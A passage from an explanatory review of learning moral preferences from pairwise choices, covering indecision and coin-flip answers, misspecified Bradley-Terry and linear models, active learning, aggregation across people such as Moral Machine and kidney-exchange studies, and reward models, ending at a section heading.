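An obvious remedy is to add a "cannot decide" button, which Flanigan and Si found also made learning faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used reports of indecision had a total error in the weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions, and 0.014 after 100. A learner that received only forced choices still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Dropping the undecided answers was worse, with an error of 0.34, because the remaining answers are not a random sample.

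To see why, suppose again that A leads on dependents by as much as B leads on years. Suppose also that these are the only two features, their weights add up to 1 and there is no noise. If the person has to choose and picks A, we learn that the weight on dependents is above 0.5. If they can also report conflict and their threshold is 0.25, we learn that the weight is above 0.625 if they pick A, and between 0.375 and 0.625 if they report conflict. Both ranges are narrower than the one from the forced choice.

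Asking people whether they were indifferent or in conflict barely changed the speed of learning, so one button for both may be enough for that purpose. The learner did about as well when it had to estimate the thresholds as when it was given them. Forced choices did better only at the most extreme level of indecision, and only assuming that people who could hardly ever decide would still give well-behaved answers.

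Real surveys would probably gain less. The simulated people reported indifference without error whenever the total evidence fell below the threshold, which gave the learner an unusually sharp boundary. The learner could also choose the pairs where such a report would be most informative, which a survey with random pairs couldn't do.

### What people mean by "flip a coin"

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people 15 questions about who should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, and another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", which they did 30% of the time.

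In the group that had to choose, 83% of votes went to the more popular patient in each pair. The other group could also choose to flip a coin. If we split the coin-flip votes evenly, assuming those voters had no preference, the popular patient's share in that group is 77%. If we ignore those votes, assuming those voters leaned the same way as everyone else, the share is 89%. The observed 83% is between these two figures. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted to flip a coin would have picked the popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. McElfresh and colleagues report that both differences from 83% are statistically significant, but each person cast 15 votes, so the votes are not independent.

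People can lean towards one patient and still not want that preference to decide the outcome. The clearest example is a pair of patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the one who drinks less, but when they could flip a coin, most did. A model trained on the forced choices would predict them well, but it would rank the heavier drinker lower every time, which most of these people apparently didn't want.

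A coin flip can also be a considered answer. Someone may firmly believe a lottery is the fair way to choose between two people who both need a kidney. Others may want to avoid responsibility for the outcome. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models choose the coin flip much less often than people do, so a researcher who used them in place of respondents would miss most of this behavior.

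### Models of indecision

In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues compared five models of when people flip a coin, all of which gave patients linear scores. Each participant answered 40 questions about patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. The table covers the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once.

| The person flips a coin when | People this model fitted best |
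|---|---|
| The two scores are close | 29 |
| Both patients have high scores | 22 |
| The two scores are far apart | 11 |
| Both patients have low scores | 8 |
| Neither patient is better by enough on every feature | 0 |

A small neural network best fitted another 30 people, and a standard logit model or random choice best fitted the remaining six. No single explanation works for everyone, but the counts are weak evidence about any one person, because the researchers fitted each model to only 20 answers. The models also performed similarly. For a typical participant, the model based on high scores gave the actual answers a probability of about 0.44, compared with about 0.41 for the standard model.

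The two most successful explanations are that there is a lot to be said for both sides and that neither side is clearly ahead. Flanigan and Si combine these in their idea of conflict. The model that never came first is a much stricter version of conflict, in which any real trade-off stops a person from choosing.

McElfresh and colleagues also report that the two models based on score differences did better than the standard one among people who had to choose. This could be a side effect of the fitting, because the researchers capped every weight at 1 and these two models count each difference twice, once for A and once against B. They could therefore represent people whose choices are more consistent than the standard model could. The two models based on high or low scores don't double the difference, and they did no better than the standard model.

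Statisticians have treated "no preference" as a third outcome since long before these studies. In the version that Davidson proposed in 1970, options with strengths $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ tie with probability

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}$$

where ν sets how common ties are. With our earlier strengths of 13.5 and 7.4 and a ν of 1, the person picks A 44% of the time, picks B 24% of the time and reports a tie 32% of the time. As *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains, the answers that aren't ties still follow the Bradley-Terry model, so A wins 64.6% of them. The "scores are close" model in the table has the same form, with a different scale for the scores.

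In Rao and Kupper's 1967 version, the person instead picks a side only when one option leads by a certain amount. With a tie setting of 2, A gets 48% and B gets 22%, so the odds of A over B rise from 1.8 to 2.2. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that this change in the odds violates Luce's choice axiom, which Davidson's version satisfies. Both versions have been adapted for training language models. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from including ties, but leaves data with human-labelled ties to future work.

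Both versions have a bigger limitation for moral surveys. They predict ties based only on how close the scores are, so they predict as many ties for the indifferent person in our example as for the conflicted one.

### The costs of asking for more

Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people may press "cannot decide" because it is easier than thinking. This would do more harm than an ordinary mistake, because the learner treats the report as precise information. In our two-feature example, if a person's true weight on dependents is 0.9, the learner would estimate it to be between 0.375 and 0.625.

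Researchers could check whether respondents are avoiding the question by including a few pairs in which one patient is better on everything the respondent cares about. Someone who can't decide between those patients is probably either avoiding the question or thinks a lottery should decide. Researchers could also follow each "cannot decide" by asking which way the person leans. That would remove the incentive to skip hard questions and separate the leaning from the person's judgement about whether it should count.

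Neither change would reveal a priority that cancels out of every pairwise question. Flanigan and Si therefore suggest asking people for their priorities directly. A person would describe in words how the rule should behave, and the researcher would turn each priority into a utility function. Pairwise answers would then help set the weights, and the person's reasons for those answers could reveal priorities they had forgotten. The researcher would still need another type of question, such as one about the overall pattern, to find weights that pairwise answers can't identify.

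Translating words into mathematics is likely to introduce errors. "Save the larger group" could mean that a rule should do so as often as possible, or that it should always do so. A rule that saves the larger group in 99 of 100 cases scores 0.99 on the first reading and 0 on the second, the same as a rule that never saves it. "A fair share for rural patients" could refer to their share of the population, of the waiting list or of the most urgent cases. Flanigan and Si reply that people probably don't have exact utilities for whole rules, so an approximate version of their real priorities may be more faithful than an exact fit to the wrong kind of model. They suggest that the learner stay uncertain about the translation and ask people again when the choice of reading would affect a decision.

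People may also give reasons that played no part in their choice. Flanigan and Si cite a tradition in psychology which holds that moral judgements often come from quick intuitions and that people supply the reasons afterwards. This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to describe how people decide. It is less serious for one who wants to learn what people want a system to do, because they can sincerely endorse a principle they first put into words when asked. The researcher could test that endorsement by showing them the decisions the principle would lead to, including ones they are likely to dislike.

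## What does a linear learner get wrong when its assumptions fail?

If someone doesn't value dependents at a fixed rate, no single weight describes their preferences, but a linear learner still estimates one. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the kind of model being fitted doesn't match the process that produced the answers. The estimated weight then depends on which questions the person was asked, so one survey may suggest that they care a great deal about dependents and another that they don't care at all.

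### The answer depends on the questions

Suppose a person values each year of life gained at 0.1 and having one or more dependents at a total of 0.8. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with these scores, so the learner's only mistake is to assume that every dependent adds the same amount. Some of the survey's pairs differ only in years, which lets the learner estimate the 0.1 correctly. The other pairs differ only in dependents.

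If those other pairs compare no dependents with one, the log-odds are 0.8 for a difference of one dependent, so the fitted weight is 0.8. If they compare none with three, the learner divides the same log-odds by three and gets a weight of 0.27. If they compare one with three, the person chooses at random and the weight is 0. The table shows each model's predictions in two new cases.

| Pairs in the survey | Weight per dependent | 3 dependents against 15 more years | 1 dependent against 5 more years |
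|---|---|---|---|
| None against one | 0.80 | Dependents (wrong) | Dependent |
| None against three | 0.27 | Years | Years (wrong) |
| One against three | 0 | Years | Years (wrong) |
| All six combinations equally | 0.23 | Years | Years (wrong) |
| *The person's own view* | | *Years* | *Dependent* |

The model in the top row assigns 2.4 points to three dependents and 1.5 points to 15 years, so it predicts that the person will choose the patient with dependents 71% of the time. The person values these at 0.8 and 1.5 points and chooses that patient only 33% of the time. But each of the first three models exactly matches the choice probabilities in its own survey, so testing it on more pairs of the same kind would not reveal any error.

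With a mixture of pairs, no single weight fits everything. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit then converges to the model with the smallest average value of

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

where p is the person's probability of choosing an option and q is the model's. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The average covers the pairs in the data, each counted as often as it appears. In the fourth row of the table, the result is a compromise. The model predicts 56% for one dependent over none, when the true figure is 69%, and 61% for three over one, when the true figure is 50%.

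A pair that the survey never shows has no influence on this average, however often a hospital would face it. Collecting more answers doesn't remove the error either. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that no Bradley-Terry model could reproduce, and fitted models to between 128 and 131,072 of them. As the sample grew, the fitted scores moved steadily closer to the best approximation, just as they did with choices that suited the model. But with the largest sample, the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for the choices that suited the model.

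Pukdee and colleagues also explain why some surveys transfer to new cases better than others. They define a property of a set of comparisons called connectivity. For a linear model, connectivity is low if the compared options hardly ever differ in some combination of features that matters in the test cases. A survey in which patients with more dependents always had more years to gain would have low connectivity, because a learner couldn't separate the two weights. The researchers trained linear scores on four collections of language-model comparisons and tested them on the same general-purpose questions. Two safety-focused collections had low connectivity to the test questions and reached 74% to 75% accuracy. A collection of online forum posts had the highest connectivity and reached 78%, although its scores separated the options less clearly. The best result, 82%, came from training on the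 same kind of question as the test. The pattern fits the theory, but four collections are too few to establish a general rule.

Getting the noise wrong seems to matter less than getting the shape of the utility wrong. In simulations, *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) fitted a Bradley-Terry model to choices whose noise didn't follow the logistic curve, and the estimated feature weights remained unbiased. A researcher who has to choose should probably check for thresholds before checking the noise curve.

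### Why Bayesian learning doesn't fix this

A Bayesian learner that considers only linear scores grows more certain of its weights even when no linear score is right. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior settles near the available model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. As data accumulate, the learner therefore approaches the same wrong answer as maximum likelihood, and its margin of error shrinks.

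In the survey that compares no dependents with one, a learner that starts with a flat prior has a posterior centred on about 0.8 after 100 answers, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Three dependents outweigh 15 years if the weight is above 0.5, and the learner gives that a probability of about 92%. After 1,000 answers, the standard deviation is 0.07 and the probability is over 99.99%. The person still disagrees that three dependents outweigh 15 years, and more answers of this kind would only make the learner more confident that they do.

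That confidence comes from the assumption of linearity, since the survey had no questions about a second or third dependent. A Bayesian learner with a separate weight for each dependent would be just as certain about the first weight but learn nothing about the others. Its prediction for a patient with three dependents would rightly remain uncertain. A flexible model is therefore useful even when the survey is too narrow to fit it properly, because the posterior shows which weights the answers don't determine.

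The width of the posterior can also be wrong. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, explains that under misspecification this width need not match how much the estimate would vary if we repeated the survey. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), a range meant to contain the best-fitting value 95% of the time can do so at a rate arbitrarily far from 95%. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that such ranges can be too narrow or too wide.

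The sandwich formula, a standard correction, estimates the variation from the model's actual errors. Comparing the corrected width with the posterior's own width sometimes gives a useful warning, but it would not reveal the problem here, because the two widths differ by less than 1% in the survey with all six combinations. The posterior accurately describes our uncertainty about the best linear weight, but that weight is still a poor guide to what the person wants.

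### When the record leaves something out

When a feature is missing, the learner also fits the data as well as it can with the features it has. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) explains that in logistic regression, this changes the other features' weights even if the missing feature is unrelated to those features. The bias grows with the missing feature's importance and with how much it varies, according to *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024).

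Suppose a person with linear utility gives each year a weight of 0.1 and each dependent 0.8, but also cares about something the record omits, which adds 2 points to patient A's utility half the time and to patient B's the other half. If A would gain 10 more years than B, the true utility gap is equally likely to be 3 or −1. The person chooses A in 95% of the first cases and 27% of the second, or 61% overall, so the fitted weight on a year drops from 0.1 to 0.045. The weight on a dependent, estimated from pairs that differ by two dependents, drops from 0.8 to 0.39. The fitted weights make the person look much less consistent than they are, but still value a dependent at about 8.7 years, close to the true figure of 8.

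The learner gets the trade-offs themselves wrong when the missing feature is correlated with a recorded one. Suppose another person doesn't care about dependents but gives 1 point to the younger patient, and the record omits age. If the patient with one more dependent is younger in 60% of pairs, older in 10% and the same age in the other 30%, the learner gives dependents a weight of 0.47. It would favour an older patient with a dependent over a younger one without, the opposite of what the person wants.

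A survey that draws each feature at random, and shows respondents only what it records, avoids most of this problem, though respondents may still guess that a patient with small children is young. The risk is greater for a model trained on real decisions, such as a surgeon's past cases, because the surgeon knew things about the patients that aren't in the charts used to train the model.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They show that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count if the survey draws pairs uniformly at random and the model can give every option any score. An option's Borda count is its average probability of beating the others, so it depends on how often the option wins rather than by how much.

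Suppose a surgeon always chooses the patient with more points, and values a patient's dependents at 2 points if they are children and 0.2 if they are adults. The surgeon knows the dependents' ages, but the chart gives only their number, and in four cases out of five they are adults. Patient B has no dependents but would gain three more years, worth 0.3 points. The surgeon chooses B over a patient with dependents 80% of the time, so a model trained on these choices and the chart ranks B higher. But dependents are worth 0.56 points on average, nearly twice as much as B's extra years, so the best choice by the surgeon's own values, given only the chart, is the patient with dependents. Noise in the surgeon's choices would reduce this error, because large differences in value would then produce more consistent choices than small ones. With Bradley-Terry noise, the surgeon would choose the patient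 with dependents 55% of the time, and the model would rank the two patients correctly.

### When choosing the questions makes it worse

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) argue in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that misspecification affects active learning methods twice, because these methods use the model both to choose questions and to interpret the answers. In our threshold example, suppose the learner assumes that every dependent counts the same and the current weight is 0.27. A question with a gap of three dependents then seems about eight times as informative as one with a gap of one, so the learner keeps comparing a patient who has no dependents with one who has three. The person chooses the patient with dependents 69% of the time, as the model predicts, so the answers give the learner no reason to ask about a patient with one dependent.

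Keswani and colleagues tested how much this matters in their paper on active learning. They compared random questions with the version-space method, which selects near-ties, and with BALD, which selects questions where the plausible weights disagree most. In each condition they simulated 50 people, with 3 to 15 features per patient and 5 to 50 questions per person. Most of these people had linear utilities, with each weight drawn at random between −1 and 1. They always fitted a linear model and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

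| Simulated people | Active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Stable, linear and free of noise | Both methods do better |
| Preferences change, 5 features | BALD often recovers and moves ahead, especially after an early change |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Both methods often do the same or worse |
| Decision trees instead of linear scores | Same or worse with few features; BALD slightly better with many |
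| Interactions between features | Both do better only if interactions are far fewer than features |
| Features missing from the record | The advantage shrinks as more are missing |
| Noise in the answers | BALD does better even with a lot of noise; the version-space method only with a little |
| Noise in the weights | Little or no advantage unless the noise is small |

Some people changed their preferences by narrowing their attention from all the features to one, either the one they had cared about most or one picked at random. Others went from one feature to all of them, or switched to entirely new weights. Active learning did worst with entirely new weights, because it still chose questions using answers that no longer applied. When people with five features narrowed their attention to the most important one after ten questions, BALD overtook random questioning within about ten more. Both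 methods recovered well when people kept four features instead of one.

The learner predicted people who decide using decision trees less accurately when features had many levels than when they were yes-or-no, whichever of the three ways of choosing questions it used. Missing features and interactions between features also lowered accuracy for all three. In most of these conditions, active learning neither helped nor hurt much, so the main loss of accuracy came from fitting the wrong kind of model.

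The results for the two kinds of noise should be compared with care because their scales differ. With five to ten features, response noise of size 2 would make someone contradict their own utility on roughly 10% of random pairs, while preference noise of size 1 would do so on about 15% to 20%. Active learning may therefore have struggled with preference noise partly because it produced more contradictory answers. A fairer comparison would set both kinds of noise to produce the same share of contradictory answers. A study of real people could measure that share by repeating questions.

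Active learning can also do lasting harm to predictions when the learner's assumptions are wrong. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, simulated people deciding whether to accept gambles. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability. When that was true, actively chosen questions led to accurate predictions faster than random ones. When people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, in which they can distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, actively chosen questions led to worse predictions than random ones throughout a run of 100 questions.

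This result is more pessimistic than that of Keswani and colleagues, perhaps partly because the two studies scored their models differently. Keswani and colleagues counted correct predictions, while Sloman and colleagues used a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. A learner that selects a narrow set of questions could predict the right option about as often as before but assign far too high a probability to its predictions.

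Sloman and colleagues also found that the harm decreased when the model assumed people's choices were noisier than they were. This precaution is easy to take, but it slows learning. To find a better way to choose questions, Tang and colleagues split the squared prediction error into three parts.

$$(\bar f - f^*)^2 + (\hat f - \bar f)^2 + 2(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)$$

Here f* is the truth, f̄ is the best model of the assumed kind and f̂ is the model the learner ends up with. The first term is error that no choice of questions can reduce, and the second is error from limited data. The third is positive when these two errors point the same way and negative when they partly cancel. Questions can therefore help in two ways, by resembling the cases where the model will be used and by shifting the estimate to offset part of the model's built-in error.

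In a simulation that fitted a straight line to a curve, a method that looked for questions both informative and representative beat methods that chose questions at random or only for their informativeness. A method that also aimed for errors to cancel out did best there and in two further simulations, on locating sources of sound and on drug levels in blood. In those two, it chose the least representative questions of any method, so representativeness isn't all that matters. None of these simulations involved choices between options, and it is unknown whether the method would help in a moral survey.

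Results for neural networks are also mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons judged by other AI models. Choosing the comparisons actively gave almost no improvement over random selection and took about 20 times as long per round, though it stabilised one weaker model. The paper tested only one active method, which differs from BALD. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random versions of five methods. The active version was clearly better for three, about equal for a fourth and no better for the fifth.

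Keswani and colleagues point out that we can fix many of these problems if we know about them in advance. If early answers are unreliable, the learner can give them less weight. If features interact, the model can include interactions and penalise unnecessary ones. Researchers therefore need ways to find out which problem their study has.

### Checks a study can run

Repeating some questions lets a study estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach in predicting each person's answers. A linear model that falls well short of it is probably missing something systematic. Repeats also help explain disagreement between people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that if each person answers a forced choice once, an even split could come from people who all answer at random, from two firmly opposed groups, or from people who all find the options impossible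 to compare. With repeats, a study can measure lasting disagreement as the rate at which two people's answers differ minus the rate at which one person's two answers differ. To distinguish all three explanations, it also needs an option to abstain, which shows how many people have no preference.

We can test a particular assumption with a few planted questions. To look for a threshold, we could compare a patient who has three dependents with one who has a single dependent but would gain five more years. If each dependent is worth 0.8, the first patient is ahead by 1.1 points and should be chosen 75% of the time. For the person in our example, who only cares whether there are any dependents, the first patient is behind by 0.5 and should be chosen 38% of the time. Once we know the value of a first dependent, 20 such questions are enough to tell the two views apart, with about a 4% chance of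 error either way. We can vary the questions by changing any feature that the two patients share.

Planted questions are even more necessary for detecting circular preferences, since trios of random patients rarely reveal them. A study could include four trios like the one in the tallying example. That takes 12 questions, which should be spread out so that people don't notice the pattern. Someone who tallies but makes a mistake 10% of the time would produce a cycle in 73% of these trios, compared with 9% for someone with a firm ranking and the same error rate. Treating two or more cycles as a warning would catch 94% of the people who tally and wrongly flag 4% of those with a firm ranking. People make more mistakes when patients are closely matched, so it is best to estimate the error rate from repeated questions of similar difficulty.

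Most studies test a model on a random sample of held-back answers, which can't show how it performs on unfamiliar cases. Researchers can test this by holding back all the answers about one kind of case. In our example, they could fit the model to pairs where nobody has more than one dependent and test it on pairs where somebody has three. The model from the top row of the table would fail this test badly, despite passing every test on pairs like those it was fitted to. The most useful cases to hold back are those that resemble the hard cases the system will face, such as patients with unusually long waits.

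Researchers can also add a curve, a step or an interaction to the model and test whether it fits significantly better. This requires no extra test questions, but it often takes many answers. If the survey draws the six combinations of dependents equally often, we would need about 260 answers to pairs that differ in dependents to have an 80% chance of detecting the threshold at the usual 5% significance level, compared with the 20 planted questions. Eight features form 28 pairs, so testing every pair for an interaction at the 5% level would produce one or two false alarms per participant. It is better to pick a few interactions in advance, based on what people say in interviews, or to pool the evidence from many participants.

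More general tests can detect when no single score per option explains the choices, but they can't confirm that a linear score would. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) tests whether a set of comparisons fits any Bradley-Terry model, and *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) extends this to a broader family. Someone with a threshold would pass both tests, since a single score for each patient explains all their choices. To detect missing features, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest fitting a range of possible scores to each option and checking how much of the variation the recorded information explains. When they applied this to chatbot comparisons that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, the method detected that the data combined two standards.

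Finally, a study that uses active learning should draw some of its questions at random from the kinds of case the system will face. Sloman and colleagues recommend including such exploratory questions. If 12 of the 60 questions in a session are random, and the researchers leave them out of the fitting, the answers provide a fair test of the model. One person's 12 answers give only a rough estimate of accuracy, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points if the true accuracy is 90%. With 100 participants, the standard error falls to about 1 point, which is precise enough to show whether the active questions have produced inaccurate models.

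## What do these failures mean for AI systems that learn from many people?

A transplant network or a carmaker needs one policy, so it has to combine the judgements of many people. If everyone has linear utility, an easy way is to average their weights. In 2017, Noothigattu and colleagues used the Moral Machine data to fit 23 weights to each of 1.3 million people, then averaged them into a single set that a car could apply in a split second.

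Each person had answered only about 14 comparisons, too few to determine 23 weights, but Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise to cancel out across so many people. They tested the averaged weights against a vote among the individual models. The averaged weights picked the vote's winner in 98.2% of 3,000 two-option dilemmas, so averaging approximates that vote well. But the votes came from fitted models rather than from the people themselves, and the test doesn't show that the vote is fair to the people who lose it.

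*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman et al., 2020) pooled participants' answers instead of their weights. It fitted one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's answers to score eight types of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. The researchers used the scores only to break ties between plans that matched the same number of patients, because no participant had chosen between, say, two patients of one type and three of another.

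The pooled scores are roughly additive. They give the lighter drinker odds of about 10 to 1 when both patients are 30 and otherwise healthy, 7 to 1 when both are 30 and have had cancer, and 6 to 1 when both are 70 and otherwise healthy. A linear model would make these odds equal. But we can infer little about any one participant from a fairly regular pooled score. Odds of 10 to 1 mean that about 9% of choices favoured the heavier drinker, but an algorithm that follows the score never favours that patient when the plans are otherwise equal.

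Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to correct this by learning a bell curve of weights from the same answers. The revised algorithm draws new weights from this curve whenever a patient and donor join the exchange. In simulations, patients who received kidneys ranked higher on average under these weights, and the algorithm still matched as many patients as possible. Some improvement was to be expected, because Freedman measured it with the same sampled weights that the algorithm used to choose matches.

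### What an average hides

Suppose 70% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 30% give it a weight of −1. The minority's answers lower the average weight to 0.4, but a model using that weight still ranks every pair as the majority does.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what happens when the groups disagree only partly. They assume that everyone within a group has the same weights, that all weight vectors have the same length, and that differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. The share of disputed cases that the minority wins is then the angle between the majority's weights and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' weights. For a 30% minority, this gives the following results.

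| Share of all pairs the groups dispute | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 17% | 29.6% |
| 50% | 25.8% |
| 83% | 12.5% |
| 94% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it loses most heavily when the disagreement is greatest. Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem persists even when people within a group differ, as they do in real groups. Fitting one model to everyone's answers may not help either. In a small experiment with Moral Machine data, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) found that a combined model performed much like a vote in which each person approves only their favourite option, which suggests that it leans towards majority opinions.

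Averaging can also give some people more influence than others. Noothigattu and colleagues averaged people's weights without first scaling them to a common length. People who answer very consistently have larger weights, so they affect the average more.

People could also misreport their weights to influence the system's decisions. Suppose a 70% majority cares only about years of life gained and the other 30% only about dependents, with each feature on a standard scale. If everyone is honest, the average weights are 0.7 on years and 0.3 on dependents. But if the majority claims weights of 0.90 on years and −0.43 on dependents, as if having dependents counted against a patient, the averages become 0.63 and 0, and the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority always wins every dispute if the two groups reach a stable outcome, where neither gains by changing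 its answers. When the groups are close in size and nearly opposed, there is no stable outcome.

This is unlikely to be a problem for a website with a million visitors, who don't know each other's weights and have little to gain. It is more serious for a small panel of hospitals or patient groups that know each other's preferences.

Other ways of combining weights also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in this two-group setting, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using their weights gives a 30% minority its way in 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying, but many people would object to letting a stranger make an important decision. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that holding a separate vote on each case also removes the incentive to lie. They also derive rules that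 maximise total utility while limiting the harm to any person or group. Both results assume linear utility.

### Linear social choice

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision. It usually assumes that voters have ranked all the candidates. A system that learns moral preferences also has to rank cases nobody has seen. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) calls its version of this problem linear social choice. Every option has known features, every voter ranks options by a weighted sum of those features, and the collective ranking must also come from a weighted sum.

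They test rules for combining preferences against two basic requirements.

- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some weighted sum ranks every pair as a majority of voters does, the rule must return that ranking.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to everyone's answers can violate both. Four patients are enough to show this.

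| Patient | Age | Time waited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 6 years |
| B | 50 | 6 years |
| C | 60 | 12 months |
| D | 61 | 13 months |

Suppose 70% of voters give a patient 1 point for each year younger and 15 points for each year waited. The other 30% put older patients first. The majority prefers D to C because D's extra month of waiting is worth 1.25 points, while C's being a year younger is worth only 1. The minority prefers D because D is older. If every voter compares all six pairs and makes no mistakes, the pooled fit gives about 0.030 points for each year younger and 0.081 for each year waited. An extra month of waiting is then worth less than 0.007 points, so the model ranks C above D even though every voter prefers D.

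The fit goes wrong because the majority's support in the other five pairs is always 70%, however large the difference between the patients. A Bradley-Terry model predicts more lopsided votes for larger differences, and it has only two weights to fit all six results. C and D are so alike that their comparison has little influence on the fitted weights.

Ge and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur with a broad family of fitting methods. A Bradley-Terry model that can give each option any score respects unanimous preferences, so the restriction to weighted sums causes this failure. Averaging the voters' own weights would also avoid it here, because the averages, 0.4 points per year younger and 10.5 per year waited, put D first. An average of linear scores can't reverse a preference that everyone shares, but a researcher would need to know each person's weights to compute the average.

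Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that meets both requirements, so the two are compatible. The rule is based on how many majority contests each option wins, and it considers only rankings that respect unanimous preferences. However, it requires full rankings, and developers usually collect scattered comparisons.

### One question per person, or two

Developers often collect very few comparisons from each person and don't record who gave which answer. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) examines what such data can reveal about a population with linear utilities. It scales everyone's weights to the same length and assumes the researcher can ask about any combination of feature differences.

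If comparison questions are spread evenly over all directions, the average direction of the questions a person would answer "yes" to is the direction of that person's weights. Averaging over many people therefore recovers the average weights from just one random question per person, and with them the option that gives the highest total utility.

One comparison per person can't show how the weights are spread around that average. For example, in one population, half the people might want younger patients to go first and half might want older ones to, while nobody cares about waiting time. In another, half might favour patients who have waited longer and half those who have waited less, while nobody cares about age. Every question would split both populations 50 to 50, so one answer per person couldn't tell them apart, however many people responded. A policy that ignores age would leave everyone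 in the first population fairly content, but it could badly disappoint half of the second.

Asking each person two questions can distinguish the two populations. In both questions, patient A is much younger than patient B, but A has waited slightly longer in one and slightly less in the other. Someone from the first population picks A both times or not at all, whereas someone from the second picks A exactly once. Ge and colleagues prove that with enough people, two comparisons per person can reveal the entire distribution of weights. One comparison per person can also be enough if it records whether the preference is strong, for almost any definition of "strong". Knowing this distribution, a researcher could choose policies that avoid very unequal outcomes, or a set of options that covers different groups.

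This result is striking, but it relies heavily on linear utility. Suppose everyone agrees that having any dependents is worth eight years of life and that further dependents add nothing. We ask people to choose between one more dependent and five more years. Those comparing no dependents with one choose the dependent, while those comparing one with two choose the years. The difference in features is the same in both questions, so a linear method would treat the different answers as disagreement, even though everyone has the same preferences.

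Without linear utility or some other structure, a system that learns from people's votes can't even be sure which option has the highest total utility. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with just two options, the same split of votes can come from populations with very different total utilities. If 60% of people slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, B may have the higher total utility even though A wins the vote. The linear model addresses this by inferring the strength of a preference from people's answers to other questions, so it can get the strength wrong if those answers don't follow a weighted sum.

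### From weights to reward models

A reward model replaces the short list of features with a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. Developers fit these scores to people's choices with the same logistic formula as before, the Bradley-Terry rule. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, uses the same rule without a separate reward model.

This removes the assumption that considerations such as honesty or politeness add up at fixed rates, because the network can learn curves and interactions. The last step is often still a weighted sum, but it adds up quantities the network has computed internally, which have no simple meaning for people. So nobody can read off how much an extra unit of honesty is worth, or ask the public whether they endorse that rate.

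The other assumptions remain. Each response still gets a single score, which puts all responses in one ranking and can't represent a preference about the overall pattern of responses. The formula also treats disagreement between people as random noise around a shared view.

Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems are fitted only to the majority's choice in each comparison, so a vote of 51 to 49 counts the same as one of 99 to 1.

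The theory also shows that a flexible score doesn't guarantee fair treatment. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that richer families of reward model, like linear scores, can fail to respect unanimous preferences. This happens because one set of parameters determines every score, so improving the fit on some comparisons can worsen it on others.

Near-copies cause another problem, even when the model can give each response any score. Suppose 60% of people prefer response X to response Y, and we add Z, a clumsier paraphrase of Y that everyone ranks just below Y. X beats each of the others 60% of the time. Y beats X 40% of the time and Z every time, for an average of 70%. If all pairs appear equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by this average, known as the Borda count, so Y overtakes X although nobody has changed their mind. Language models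 produce paraphrases easily, so the mix of responses in the data could affect what the reward model favours. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but it requires someone to decide how similar responses must be to count as close.

### Why optimisation magnifies small errors

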